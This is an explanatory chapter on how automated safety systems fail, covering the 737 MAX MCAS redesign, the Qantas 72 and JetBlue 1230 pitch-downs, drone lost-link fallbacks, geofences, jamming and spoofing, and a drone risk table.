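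### The redesign and the changes in the rules

Regulators kept the MAX on the ground for 20 months. In the summary of its review, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the size of the stabiliser movement as separate safety issues. Boeing changed the software to deal with each:

- MCAS now starts only if both vanes agree. They differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 on the Ethiopian one, so MCAS would not have run on any of the three.
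- It activates only once in response to a false high reading. If both vanes somehow gave the same wrong value, the pilots could trim back after that activation without facing another five seconds later.
- Its movement has a limit that leaves the pilots able to raise the nose with the column alone. The Lion Air first officer could not do so at 93 pounds.

Comparing two vanes can reveal a disagreement but not which vane is right. MCAS can stay off in that case because the aircraft needs it only at unusually steep angles. Systems that must keep working use three or more sensors and vote between them. With the redesign, a bad vane may still trigger the stick shaker and cause conflicting speed readings, but the stabiliser does not keep moving.

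Boeing also revised the manuals and training, but evidence about how pilots would react remained disputed. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during recertification, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. This finding matters more for any remaining claim about crew response than for the comparison of vane readings, which works without the pilot.

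In its 2019 report, the NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alarm a fault could trigger whenever they assume that pilots will respond immediately. It wanted the requirement to cover all airliners, because other manufacturers might have relied on the same assumptions. It also asked for validated methods of testing how pilots recognise failures, and for cockpit systems that direct crews to the most urgent action. A simulator test under the first recommendation would have combined MCAS with the stick shaker and the false speed warnings.

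The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020. According to the National Academies, it was meant to strengthen the FAA's direct oversight of certification and add safety reporting requirements. With closer oversight, the FAA might have noticed the 2016 increase in MCAS's authority in time to reassess the rating.

In 2024, the FAA updated its system-safety rule and guidance, carrying out Congress's request for clear records of failure modes and pilot response times. For MCAS, such records should have included a vane failure and all the alarms it triggered, and listed the test pilot's ten-second response time beside the four seconds that the FAA's guidance allowed. The older guidance had already required manufacturers to design systems and warnings to minimise crew errors. The new documentation makes it easier for a reviewer to challenge an optimistic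 assumption about pilots, if the manufacturer includes the unfavourable results.

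## Airbus pitch-downs in 2008 and 2025: corrupted data in computers built to tolerate faults

The original MCAS relied on one vane at a time. An Airbus A330 has three vanes, each feeding its own data unit, and its five flight control computers check the data and one another. Even so, false readings from a single unit made Qantas flight 72 pitch down twice in October 2008, injuring at least 119 people. In October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down while on autopilot. Within a month, regulators barred thousands of similar aircraft from carrying passengers until mechanics changed the flight control software or replaced the computers.

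### Fly-by-wire and envelope protection

The sidestick in these aircraft has no mechanical connection to the tail. It sends an electrical signal to computers, which calculate how far each control surface should move and command the hydraulics to move it. This arrangement is called fly-by-wire, and the rules for interpreting the pilot's input are called a control law. In normal law, the computers take a stick movement as a request and calculate how to carry it out. In direct law, the control surfaces follow the stick. Alternate law lies between the two, and the computers switch to it when certain faults prevent them from providing every protection reliably.

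An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely. Envelope protection limits a pilot who pulls the stick fully back to the steepest safe angle of attack. If the measured angle passes a set limit, the computers lower the nose whatever the pilot is doing. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report on Qantas 72 by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the A330 also had a function called anti pitch-up compensation. It countered the tendency of swept-wing aircraft to pitch up at high speed and a steep angle of attack.

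Airbus limited both stall protection and anti pitch-up compensation. In the conditions of Qantas 72, stall protection could move the elevators, the hinged panels on the tail, by about 4 degrees. Anti pitch-up compensation could move them by 6 degrees. Stall protection waited two seconds before acting below 500 feet, and anti pitch-up compensation worked only above Mach 0.65 with the flaps and landing gear up. A brief false reading was therefore unlikely to push the nose down near the ground.

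### Redundancy and voting

Each A330 carries three air data inertial reference units, or ADIRUs, which supply airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other measurements. Three primary flight control computers receive data from all of them. One primary computer acts as master and calculates the commands, and another can take over if the master fails. Two secondary computers, with different hardware and software, provide a further backup. Every computer has two channels that do the same calculation separately, using programs that different teams wrote. If the results differ by too much for too long, the computer stops performing that task.

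When three units measure the same thing, the usual way to combine their readings is to take the middle value, or median. With readings of 2.3, 2.4 and 50.6 degrees, the average is 18.4 but the median is 2.4. The median stays within the range of the two good readings, however large a single false one is.

To calculate angle of attack, the Airbus computers averaged the readings from the left vane and one of the two right vanes, and used the median of all three only to check for outliers. Airbus did not use the median as the angle of attack because the two right vanes sit close together on the fuselage, and when the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both can be wrong in the same direction. The median would then be one of their readings, even if the left vane was closest to the truth. Airbus therefore needed another way to keep a false value out of the average.

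### Qantas 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

Qantas 72 left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 315 people on board. At 12:40:26 local time, in smooth air at 37,000 feet, air data inertial reference unit 1 (ADIRU 1) began to send intermittent wrong values, or spikes, including false angles of attack that it marked as valid. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, the captain's speed and altitude displays fluctuated, and the crew heard stall and overspeed warnings. None of the messages at that stage indicated a problem with the flight controls.

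The primary computers checked the angle of attack 25 times a second. When one vane's reading was too far from the median, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds instead of current readings. If the discrepancy lasted more than a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. After the 1.2 seconds, they took one fresh average without comparing the vanes or limiting how fast the value could change. By then a short spike would be over, and a long one would have caused the computers to reject the unit. But the logic did not protect against a short spike followed by another at the moment the 1.2 seconds ended.

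Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movement of the first pitch-down in a simulation with this sequence:

| Time since the first spike began | Left vane's reading, as sent by ADIRU 1 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Jumps from 2.3° to 50.6° | Held at 2.3° |
| Less than 1 second | Returns to normal | Held at 2.3° |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° again | About 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
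| 1.2 to 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | About 26° |
| After 1.6 seconds | Returns to normal | Falls gradually to the true value |

At 26 degrees, stall protection and anti pitch-up compensation together moved the elevators by 10 degrees. The average also passed a plausibility check, because the computers switched stall protection off only for angles below −10 or above 30 degrees. The limit on how fast the value could change was meant to block sudden false jumps, but here it slowed the return to the correct angle. The nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds.

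The captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before he could begin climbing. The pitch-down threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. Twelve people suffered serious injuries, and another 39 needed hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

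The two channels of the master computer had sampled the spikes at slightly different times and computed different elevator positions, so that computer handed control of the elevators to another primary computer, which used the same algorithm. Less than three minutes later, a more complicated series of spikes produced a second pitch-down, of 3.5 degrees, and the aircraft lost 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth, Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

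Separate teams wrote the programs for the two channels, which protects against a programmer's mistake. But both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the error.

### How rare the Qantas fault was

Airbus developed the A330's flight controls in 1991 and 1992, using peer reviews, a system safety assessment, simulations and tests. Its engineers considered whether two units might send similar false angles at the same time, and judged it extremely improbable. They did not identify the danger of repeated spikes from one unit in any of this work.

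The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic because it thought a worse outcome very unlikely. The flaw had caused one accident in more than 28 million flight hours, which is within the limit for hazardous effects of one in 10 million hours. But one event is weak evidence about a rate, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 1.1 billion hours to one in 5 million, which is twice the limit. If the ATSB had classed the effect as catastrophic, the limit would have been one in a billion hours, and the observed rate would have been about 36 times that.

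The spikes probably arose because the ADIRU's processor attached the label of one measurement to the value of another and sent out an unrelated number as an angle of attack. This failure is known to have occurred three times in 128 million hours of unit operation, or about once every 43 million hours. Oddly, all three failures were on Qantas A330s. The ADIRU on Qantas 72 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006, and the third failure came in December 2008 on another of the airline's A330s.

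From 2003 to 2008, Qantas and its associated airline Jetstar flew their A330s for 312,834 hours. With three units per aircraft, that is about 940,000 unit hours. At the worldwide average rate, 0.02 failures would be expected in that time, but three occurred. The ATSB found nothing in the aircraft, their maintenance or their operation to explain the difference. It concluded that a few units probably had a marginal hardware weakness, which a rare trigger exposed. If so, the worldwide average understated the risk for aircraft carrying those units.

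Investigators never identified the trigger. They examined software errors, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including signals from a naval station near Learmonth, and found each unlikely. They did not have enough evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off the affected ADIRU if a particular fault message appeared. EASA made this mandatory in November. The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes the permanent fix, which did not depend on the pilots. Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle-of-attack readings oscillate. Qantas had an interim version of the fix on all its A330s by November 2009.

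### JetBlue 1230 and the recall of a software version

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the US agency's records. The crew diverted to Tampa.

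Two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, control the pitch of an A320. In its report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause of the pitch-down and noted that the autopilot had stayed on. JetBlue's mechanics replaced the computer, and the new one passed its test.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. According to its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the vulnerability arose when one model of the computer, the ELAC B, ran software version L104. Earlier versions did not have it. In the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft beyond its structural strength. The alert describes the modification that installed L104 as "supporting safety beyond standard", so a safety improvement seems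 to have introduced the vulnerability.

EASA issued an emergency directive the same day, and the FAA (2026) later published the matching order it had sent to US operators. Airlines had to remove L104 from each affected aircraft before its next flight after 29 November. They could fly an aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a maintenance base. About 6,000 aircraft might need the work, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025).

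The remedy was to reinstall the previous software version, L103+. Airbus estimated the work would take three hours of labour. Mechanics could load the old software into some computers but had to replace others. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that older aircraft generally needed new hardware, while newer ones needed only the software.

Airbus could act this quickly because it had an earlier version that it considered sound. It had none in 2008, because the faulty algorithm dated from the A330's original design.

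### Whether radiation caused the JetBlue pitch-down

A high-energy particle that hits a chip can flip a bit, one of the zeros and ones in which a computer stores numbers. In a whole number, flipping the bit worth 32 turns a 2 into a 34. The chip is usually undamaged, and the error disappears once the software overwrites the number, so investigators have little to find.

Daniels, who helped write the software standard DO-178C, explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) why a software change can matter even though the particle strikes hardware. Airliners typically use memory that corrects flipped bits, but this does not protect numbers inside the processor. The main defence is to have several channels do the same calculation and outvote the one with the error. Programmers can also add protection in software. For the Airbus A380's landing gear system, Daniels and his colleagues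 stored three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so that the software could detect and repair a corrupted copy.

Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not check and that lacked enough protection of this kind. He acknowledges that this is a guess, since Airbus has published no further details. Thales, which makes the ELAC, told Reuters that the function in question depends on software outside its responsibility, according to a message in a safety engineers' discussion, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*

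The authorities have been more cautious than Airbus about the cause. The NTSB's account says Airbus's preliminary assessment found a concern with the ELAC software's design that may have contributed, but does not mention radiation. EASA's *Flight Controls* (2026), the directive that replaced the emergency order in July 2026, does not mention radiation either, and calls a computer malfunction a "possible contributing factor". BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, an early notice from the French investigators, says the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds and probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to the other.

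Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus point to that notice. They allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot fault during such switchovers, as AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports. They are seeking damages, and no investigator has confirmed the allegation. The switchover is also compatible with the radiation explanation, because a corrupted number could have caused the switchover or passed through it.

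The evidence that L104 had a weakness is considerably stronger than the evidence that a particle triggered it on this flight. Even if one did, the particle may not have come from a solar flare. Daniels suspects that flipped bits are common at cruising altitude, where cosmic rays can cause them at any time. The NTSB has had the ELACs examined at a Thales plant in France and has sent other components to their manufacturers. NTSB Reports still listed the investigation as ongoing in August 2026.

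### Rare faults in large fleets

A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 18 million flight hours annually. At that rate, a fault as rare as the one on Qantas 72, at one in 28 million hours, would occur about every 19 months. A condition exactly at the hazardous limit would occur nearly twice a year, and one at the catastrophic limit about once every 56 years on average.

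These averages rest on the assumption that faults occur independently across aircraft and at a constant rate. The ADIRU failures fit that assumption badly because they clustered in a few units. A vulnerable software version fits it even less well because all the aircraft running it share the design error. If solar radiation can trigger the fault, a solar storm would raise the risk for many of them during the same few hours. The risk in those hours could be much higher than a low average over several years would suggest.

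In 2025, regulators also gave more weight to the worst case than to what had happened. They stopped thousands of aircraft because of a possible structural failure; the 100-foot loss of altitude alone would hardly have justified doing so. They acted within 29 days of the incident, before the NTSB had established the cause. After the first 737 MAX crash, by contrast, the FAA relied on pilots to manage the fault while Boeing rewrote the software.

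### The case for envelope protection

Qantas 72 would not have pitched down without envelope protection, but pilots on all other flights would have lost a defence against stalling. The benefit is hard to measure because a prevented stall seldom leads to an investigation. Comparing accident rates does not isolate it either, because aircraft with envelope protection are also newer in other ways.

In January 2009, an A320 lost power in both engines after hitting geese over New York. The captain ditched it in the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. He had started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, and the NTSB concluded that this kept the aircraft in normal law, the flight-control mode that includes stall protection. Late in the descent, the aircraft was slow enough for that protection to engage, so he could pull the stick fully back without stalling. Nobody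 can prove that he would have stalled without it, but he would have had very little height in which to recover.

Air France flight 447, an A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows what can happen without stall protection. French investigators concluded that ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed and that the flight controls had dropped to alternate law, which lacks that protection. The pilot flying repeatedly pulled back on the sidestick, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. In normal law, the computers would have limited the angle of attack despite his inputs.

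On Air France 447, the computers withdrew the protection because the airspeed readings disagreed, while on Qantas 72 they kept it and acted on a false angle of attack. Designers have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate before the computers stop intervening, and people can be hurt if that threshold is too high or too low. The redesigned A330 algorithm reduces this problem because the computers can reject one erratic unit and keep protecting the aircraft with data from the other two.

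## Drones and cars cut off from their operators: lost links, false positions and remote takeover

On 2 August 2010, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter lost its radio link and did not follow the instructions its programmers had stored in advance. It flew 23 miles in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace near Washington. The airline pilots on Qantas 72 and the two 737 MAX flights could at least pull on the controls, but a remote pilot has no way to control the aircraft once the radio link fails. The aircraft then has only its stored instructions.

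### The Fire Scout that did not turn back

The helicopter was an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed version of a small piloted helicopter. It was nearly 24 feet long and weighed up to 3,150 pounds, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. The Navy was testing six Fire Scouts for reconnaissance. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that this one was supposed to follow a programmed route over Webster Field, an annex of the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland.

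The operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff (FlightGlobal, 2010). The software should then have brought the helicopter back to base. Instead, the helicopter flew north-northwest at 2,000 feet and crossed the outer ring of the restricted zone around the capital, with no reported conflicts with other aircraft, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. Its transponder, the radio that identifies it to air traffic controllers, was sending the code for lost communications, and the Navy kept the FAA informed. The operators eventually switched to a second ground control station, regained the link and ordered the helicopter to land at Webster Field.

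The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and that the software dropped the routine and the helicopter kept flying. That account is second-hand, and the Navy's published statements do not include this detail. If it is right, the operators gave a command that would have been harmless a few seconds earlier. Leveson's method of hazard analysis looks for this kind of mistimed command.

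Testers could easily have missed such an error. The Fire Scouts had flown a little over 1,000 hours since December 2006, and even 1,000 hours free of the error would have shown only, with 95 percent confidence, that it occurred less than once in about 330 hours. Flight hours are also a poor measure because lost-link software runs only when the link is lost. Suppose the routine took a tenth of a second to start and the operators sent a command every 10 seconds on average. A command would then arrive during that tenth of a second in about one lost link out of 100, and testers would have to cut the link some 300 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the error once. The error might be more common than this, since an operator who notices the link weakening will probably send more commands.

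The Navy restricted how the Fire Scouts could operate, developed a correction to the software and expected to resume flights in early September.

### What a drone does when the link is gone

Losing the link is a routine event for drones, so designers have to treat it as part of normal operation. They have four basic choices:

| Standing instruction | What the drone needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
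| Continue the planned route | Position, heading and enough battery | The operator would have cancelled or changed the plan |
| Hold position | Position, heading and enough power to resist the wind | The wind carries the drone off, or the battery runs out |
| Return to the launch point | All of the above, a correct stored home position and a clear path | The home position is wrong, something is in the way, or a headwind drains the battery |
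| Land immediately | Height above the ground and a safe surface below | There is water, traffic or a crowd underneath |

Continuing the mission after losing the link is the easiest response to program. It suits a survey flight over empty land but is much less suitable for an armed drone, because nobody could call off an attack.

A drone holding its position has to keep flying against the wind. If its top airspeed is 12 metres a second and the wind blows at 16, it drifts downwind at 4 metres a second, and after a minute it is 240 metres away.

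A drone uses satellite navigation to find its position and a compass to find which way it is facing. If the compass is wrong, the drone flies in the wrong direction even when its position is correct. In a simple model of the autopilot, a compass error rotates every correction by the same angle, and the drone approaches its target at its flying speed multiplied by the cosine of that angle. With an error of 60 degrees, it spirals in, getting closer at half its flying speed. At 90 degrees it circles without getting any closer, and beyond 90 degrees each correction takes it further away. To someone on the ground, it looks as if the drone is leaving on purpose. Afman and colleagues list tall buildings, cellphone towers and solar flares among the things that can disturb a small drone's satellite navigation or compass.

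A drone that turns for home after losing its link may not have enough battery to get there against the wind. With an airspeed of 12 metres a second and a tailwind of 8 metres a second, a drone covers 1.2 kilometres in one minute. Flying back against the same wind, it makes only 4 metres a second and needs five minutes. If its autopilot reserves only as much battery for the return as it used on the way out, the drone will come down about a fifth of the way home.

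Each instruction depends on different equipment, so the best choice depends on what else has failed. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that NASA built for a research drone with eight rotors. If the system estimates that the drone is likely to have lost navigation, it recommends landing at once. If the command link is lost, it recommends returning to the launch point or landing at a prepared site. If only the link to the mission planning computer is down, it recommends holding position. When several things fail together, landing takes priority over returning, and returning over holding, which makes sense because a drone without navigation cannot find its way back.

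### Geofences

A geofence is a virtual boundary that a drone's software either prevents it from crossing or responds to when it does. When one model of display drone crosses its geofence, it first turns back towards its launch point, and if it does not get back inside the boundary, its motors shut down.

A moving drone keeps travelling forward as it falls after its motors shut down. From a height of 50 metres, a drone moving at 15 metres a second would fall for about 3.2 seconds and land some 48 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. If the area beyond the boundary is full of spectators, the software has to act before the drone gets that close. NASA's drone carries a device called Safeguard, which calculates five times a second where the aircraft would come down if it lost all power, and issues a warning if that path would cross the boundary. Safeguard runs on its own hardware, and its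 developers built it to NASA's standard for safety-critical software on uncrewed spacecraft. The drone's ordinary autopilot is a commercial product that was not built to that standard, so the simpler and more trustworthy Safeguard monitors it.

A geofence is only as good as the drone's knowledge of its own position. When that is wrong, the fence moves with the error.

### Ending a flight that nobody can command

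A drone may keep flying normally after its operators lose control of it. Afman and colleagues recount that in October 2015, US Army pilots lost control of a hand-held drone over Columbus, Georgia, and told air traffic controllers that it was heading southwest with about 40 minutes of fuel. At 30 miles an hour, it could have flown another 20 miles and fallen on someone anywhere along that path.

Afman and colleagues argue that such a flight should end quickly and on purpose. With nobody on board, safety means keeping the crash away from people, and operators usually know more about the ground beneath the drone than about the place where it would run out of power. They suggest that a drone flying over empty fields might carry a kill switch to stop it from drifting into a nearby schoolyard. For a drone flying over a crowd, they would prefer wings that let it glide to a safer place.

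According to The Register, operators in Afghanistan could not regain control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, after it failed to follow its safety procedures. A piloted US fighter shot the drone down before it could cross the border.

The Fire Scout incident shows why a drone should not always end its flight as soon as it loses its link. The operators needed time to switch ground stations. If a device on board had ended the flight immediately, a helicopter weighing more than a ton would have crashed in Maryland because of a fault they could fix. A better rule is to wait while the drone is over ground where it can safely crash, and to end the flight before it leaves that area. The safe area has to be worked out beforehand.

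How a drone comes down also affects the risk. Afman and colleagues cite a French limit of 69 joules on the energy with which a drone may hit the ground. A 2.5-kilogram quadcopter reaches that limit after falling less than 3 metres. A parachute slows the descent, but it needs height to open, and its lines can tangle if the drone is tumbling. The wind also carries the drone further if the parachute opens higher up. Airbags work at lower heights. Afman and colleagues also consider small explosive charges that would break a drone into lighter pieces.

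If the operator triggers such a device by radio, it will fail along with the command link unless it has a separate link. If onboard software triggers it, a false reading can bring down a healthy drone. Designers therefore have to treat the device as a new source of unsafe control actions, even though it is meant to prevent them.

### Two drone shows that ended in the water

On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 small drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne for a display before a football match, and 427 of them ended up in the water. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* shows how fallback procedures can fail when conditions are outside the limits they depend on.

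The manufacturer's wind limit was 15.6 knots. The pilot had measured gusts of up to 14 knots at ground level, but the drones met winds of more than twice the limit in the show area. The ground control computer displayed the wind speed at the aircraft, but the pilot did not know about this display, and the software gave no alarm. Within 90 seconds of the launch command, more than half of the drones were reporting errors, mostly because they were out of position.

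The pilot ordered the swarm to hold position but had not selected any aircraft, so the command did nothing. The pilot tried again five seconds later. The drones were programmed to fly as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors to avoid one another, so sending the whole swarm home would probably have caused many collisions. The pilot instead tried to recall only those with the worst errors. When the copilot had one fly-away under control, the pilot told the copilot to disarm it. About 40 seconds after the hold command reached the swarm, the ground station began to lose contact with almost 400 drones. Some were then trying to hold position, some were returning and others were landing where they were, in the harbour.

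The incident began with wind too strong for the drones to hold position, not with an attacker or a broken radio. Most of the remaining options would put the drones in the water. Afterwards the operator introduced test flights with single drones to measure the wind in the show area, and added points in the launch sequence where the crew could stop. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an active wind alarm.

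A smaller failure, with a different operator and cause, happened in Sydney on 25 May 2026. The British company Skymagic was flying about 1,000 drones over Cockle Bay during the Vivid Sydney festival when some began to leave the formation. Cove (2026) reports in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling* that 83 fell into the harbour and six came down on land or structures, including a bridge. No injuries were reported.

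In SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*, Skymagic said that an unforeseen change in radio frequencies had made the drones' positions less accurate. Some then made fail-safe landings, and those that reached the geofence shut down and fell. Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet* quotes a company statement that the pilots first stopped the whole fleet in the air and then brought the unaffected drones home. If so, the fallbacks saved about nine in ten drones, whereas in Melbourne only 73 of the 500 stayed out of the water.

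Accounts differ on whether they also protected the spectators. Skymagic maintained that no drone had left the safety boundary. A witness quoted in Nelson (2026), in *Earth-Bound*, said the drones seemed well outside their zone and that one fell within metres of people he was with. Both accounts could be true if the boundary was closer to the public than he supposed. The recorded positions should settle the question if they are reliable, but they may not be, because inaccurate positions set off the failure.

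The cause is also uncertain. Skymagic spoke of outside interference but saw no early sign of foul play, which would fit an accidental disturbance from other radio equipment. Carter Capner's *Skymagic RPAS accident*, a law firm's summary of an aviation database, attributes the landings to a lost satellite signal. Disrupted position corrections are another possible cause. Ordinary satellite positions can be several metres out, which is too inaccurate for drones flying 1.5 metres apart, so the Melbourne drones received corrections through a fixed receiver nearby that improved their accuracy to centimetres. If the Sydney fleet did too, a disturbance on the channel carrying the corrections would have degraded its positions even though the satellite signals were sound. The ATSB (2026) lists the accident under "datalink" as well as "collision with terrain", which is compatible with this explanation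 but does not prove it. The bureau expected to finish its investigation in the last quarter of 2026. The festival replaced its remaining drone shows with fireworks.

In *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue from the Sydney failure that emergency landing should be a basic function of autonomous aircraft. They point out that an aircraft cannot pull over as a car can. It has to recognise the problem, find a landing place clear of people and reach it, possibly with damaged equipment. The Melbourne drones' landing mode took each drone straight down without searching for a landing place. That is acceptable over a closed-off stretch of harbour but would be reckless for a delivery drone above a street.

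### Jamming and false positions

Interference with a drone can be deliberate or accidental. Jamming drowns out a radio signal so that the receiver can't pick it up. A drone whose command link is jammed follows its lost-link instruction, while one that loses satellite navigation no longer has the position data it needs to hold its place or return. A drone that loses both can do little except land.

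Accelerometers and gyroscopes can bridge a short gap in satellite navigation by tracking how the drone has moved since its last good position, but the error in the calculated position grows quickly. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high puts the position out by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

False satellite signals, known as spoofing, are harder to notice because the drone still appears to have a good position. If a drone is hovering at its assigned point and its receiver starts to report a position 200 metres too far east, the autopilot flies 200 metres west to correct the error. The operator's map then shows the drone back at its assigned point. A geofence boundary 150 metres to the west gives no warning when the drone crosses it, because the false position is still inside the boundary. Every component has worked as designed, as the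 software did on the 737 MAX.

Simple health checks may not catch false satellite signals. NASA's system judges navigation by how many satellites the receiver picks up and how well they are spread across the sky. This is a good way to notice a weak signal, but a convincing false one could pass. A second satellite receiver on the same drone would not help either, since it would pick up the same false signals.

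The defence against a false position is to compare it with data that the false signal cannot affect. If the satellite position jumps 200 metres in a second and the accelerometers have recorded no such movement, the software should reject it. The software can also compare camera images of the ground with a map. After the Melbourne accident, the ATSB manually checked the positions on the ground station's screen against security camera footage, found that they matched and ruled out spoofing.

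An intruder may also try to take over the command channel or the software behind it. Afman and colleagues note that researchers had already published examples of drone hijacking. Many ground stations run on ordinary computers and phones, so the weak point may be far from the aircraft. They recommend that manufacturers test how every communication protocol handles malformed messages, protect the software on both the drone and the ground station, and monitor it in flight for unusual behaviour. They also warn that downloaded software updates can carry an attack, but manufacturers need updates to repair the weaknesses they find.

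A drone's fallback can help an attacker even when it works as designed. Afman and colleagues point out that if a drone is programmed to hover and land when it loses its link, someone who blocks the link can collect the drone and its cargo. The predictable behaviour that air traffic controllers want from a drone without a link also makes it easier to steal.

### One delivery flight through a risk assessment

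A delivery drone over a town puts two groups at risk, the people below and the people in other aircraft. NASA's system deals with the first group during the flight. About once a second, it estimates the chance that the drone will lose control, using data on its motors, batteries, autopilot and the wind. It also estimates the chance that a crash would kill or seriously injure a bystander, based on where the drone would fall, how many people are there and whether it would go through a roof. It then looks up a response:

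| Chance of losing control | Chance of a casualty under 25% | 25 to 50% | 50 to 75% | 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Land now | Land now | Land now | Land now |
| 10 to 50% | Carry on | Return | Return | Land now |
| 1 to 10% | Carry on | Return | Return | Return |
| Under 1% | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on | Ask the operator or carry on |

"Return" here means flying back to the launch point or landing at a prepared site.

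For example, a drone might carry a parcel across a river and then over a market square. Above the river, the chance of losing control is 0.5 percent and the chance of hitting anyone is 10 percent, so the drone carries on. Over the market, the chance of hitting anyone rises to 60 percent, but the drone still carries on because it is working normally. Then one motor starts to overheat, and the chance of losing control climbs to 5 percent. Under the table, the drone must now return. If the chance of losing control reaches 50 percent, the drone must land immediately, even though the market is directly below, because a controlled descent there is better than an uncontrolled fall.

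Because the categories are coarse, a drone can be required to return while a riskier one continues. If a drone has a 40 percent chance of losing control and a 20 percent chance of hurting someone if it does, its overall casualty risk is the product of the two, 8 percent, and the table has it continue. A drone with figures of 2 and 30 percent has an overall risk of 0.6 percent but must return. The designers could avoid this by using narrower bands or by basing the decision on the overall risk. But NASA's specialists estimated some of the probabilities by judgement, and a finer table could make these rough inputs look more precise than they are.

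The bottom-right cell requires an operator who can answer. If the link has failed, the drone can only carry on or follow the separate rule for a lost command link, which is to return.

A table like this one is used to manage risk from moment to moment. Before the flight, an assessor would also want to know how often the link fails and how reliably the fallback works. If the link fails once in 100 flight hours and the fallback goes wrong one time in 1,000, the drone will fly out of control about once in 100,000 hours. Whether that is good enough depends on what the drone is flying over. That rate might be acceptable over farmland, but a company that flies 100,000 hours a year over a city should expect about one such flight every year.

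The same calculation shows where money is best spent. Halving the failure rate of either the radio or the fallback halves the result. Flying along the river instead of over the market also lowers the chance of a casualty, without any change to the drone.

### Why failure rates do not work for attackers

The calculation for the delivery drone assumes that the link and the fallback fail by accident and independently of each other, so it doesn't hold if somebody blocks the link on purpose. The attacker then chooses when the link fails, and the rate of once in 100 hours no longer applies. If the attacker disrupts satellite navigation at the same time, a fallback that relies on it may fail almost every time instead of one time in 1,000.

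Cars that receive commands or software by radio have the same problem, as their ISO 26262 scores show. If a car's steering turns by itself on a mountain road with no barrier, the result could be fatal (severity 3) and few drivers could prevent it (controllability 3). A car that spends less than 1 percent of its time on such roads has an exposure of only 2, so the total is 8, which gives integrity level B. But an intruder with access to the steering can wait for the mountain road. Exposure is then effectively 4, which raises the total to 10 and the level to D.

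The risk is greater in a large fleet because an intruder could use a weakness in the shared software to affect many cars on the same evening. Random steering faults affect only a few cars each year, in different places and at different times. A shared weakness resembles the design errors on the A330 and the A320, except that an attacker deliberately looks for the conditions that trigger it.

Even the stricter level D would not show how hard the car is to break into, although its more rigorous reviews will find some of the programming errors that an intruder could use. To judge that difficulty, engineers have to ask who could reach the vehicle's controls and by what route, what an intruder could do after getting through each barrier, and how soon the manufacturer would notice. The answers can also go out of date overnight, because a secure car becomes insecure when somebody discovers a flaw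 in it, even though the car itself has not changed. A hydraulic pump's failure rate, by contrast, stays much the same from one week to the next.

Physical limits are among the few protections that work against both random faults and intruders. One example is a steering motor that is too weak to overpower the driver, provided that the limit is in the motor itself and not in software that an intruder could rewrite. For a drone, the equivalent is a light airframe on a route that keeps it away from people.

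## Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023: crashes shaped by the cars' own safety responses

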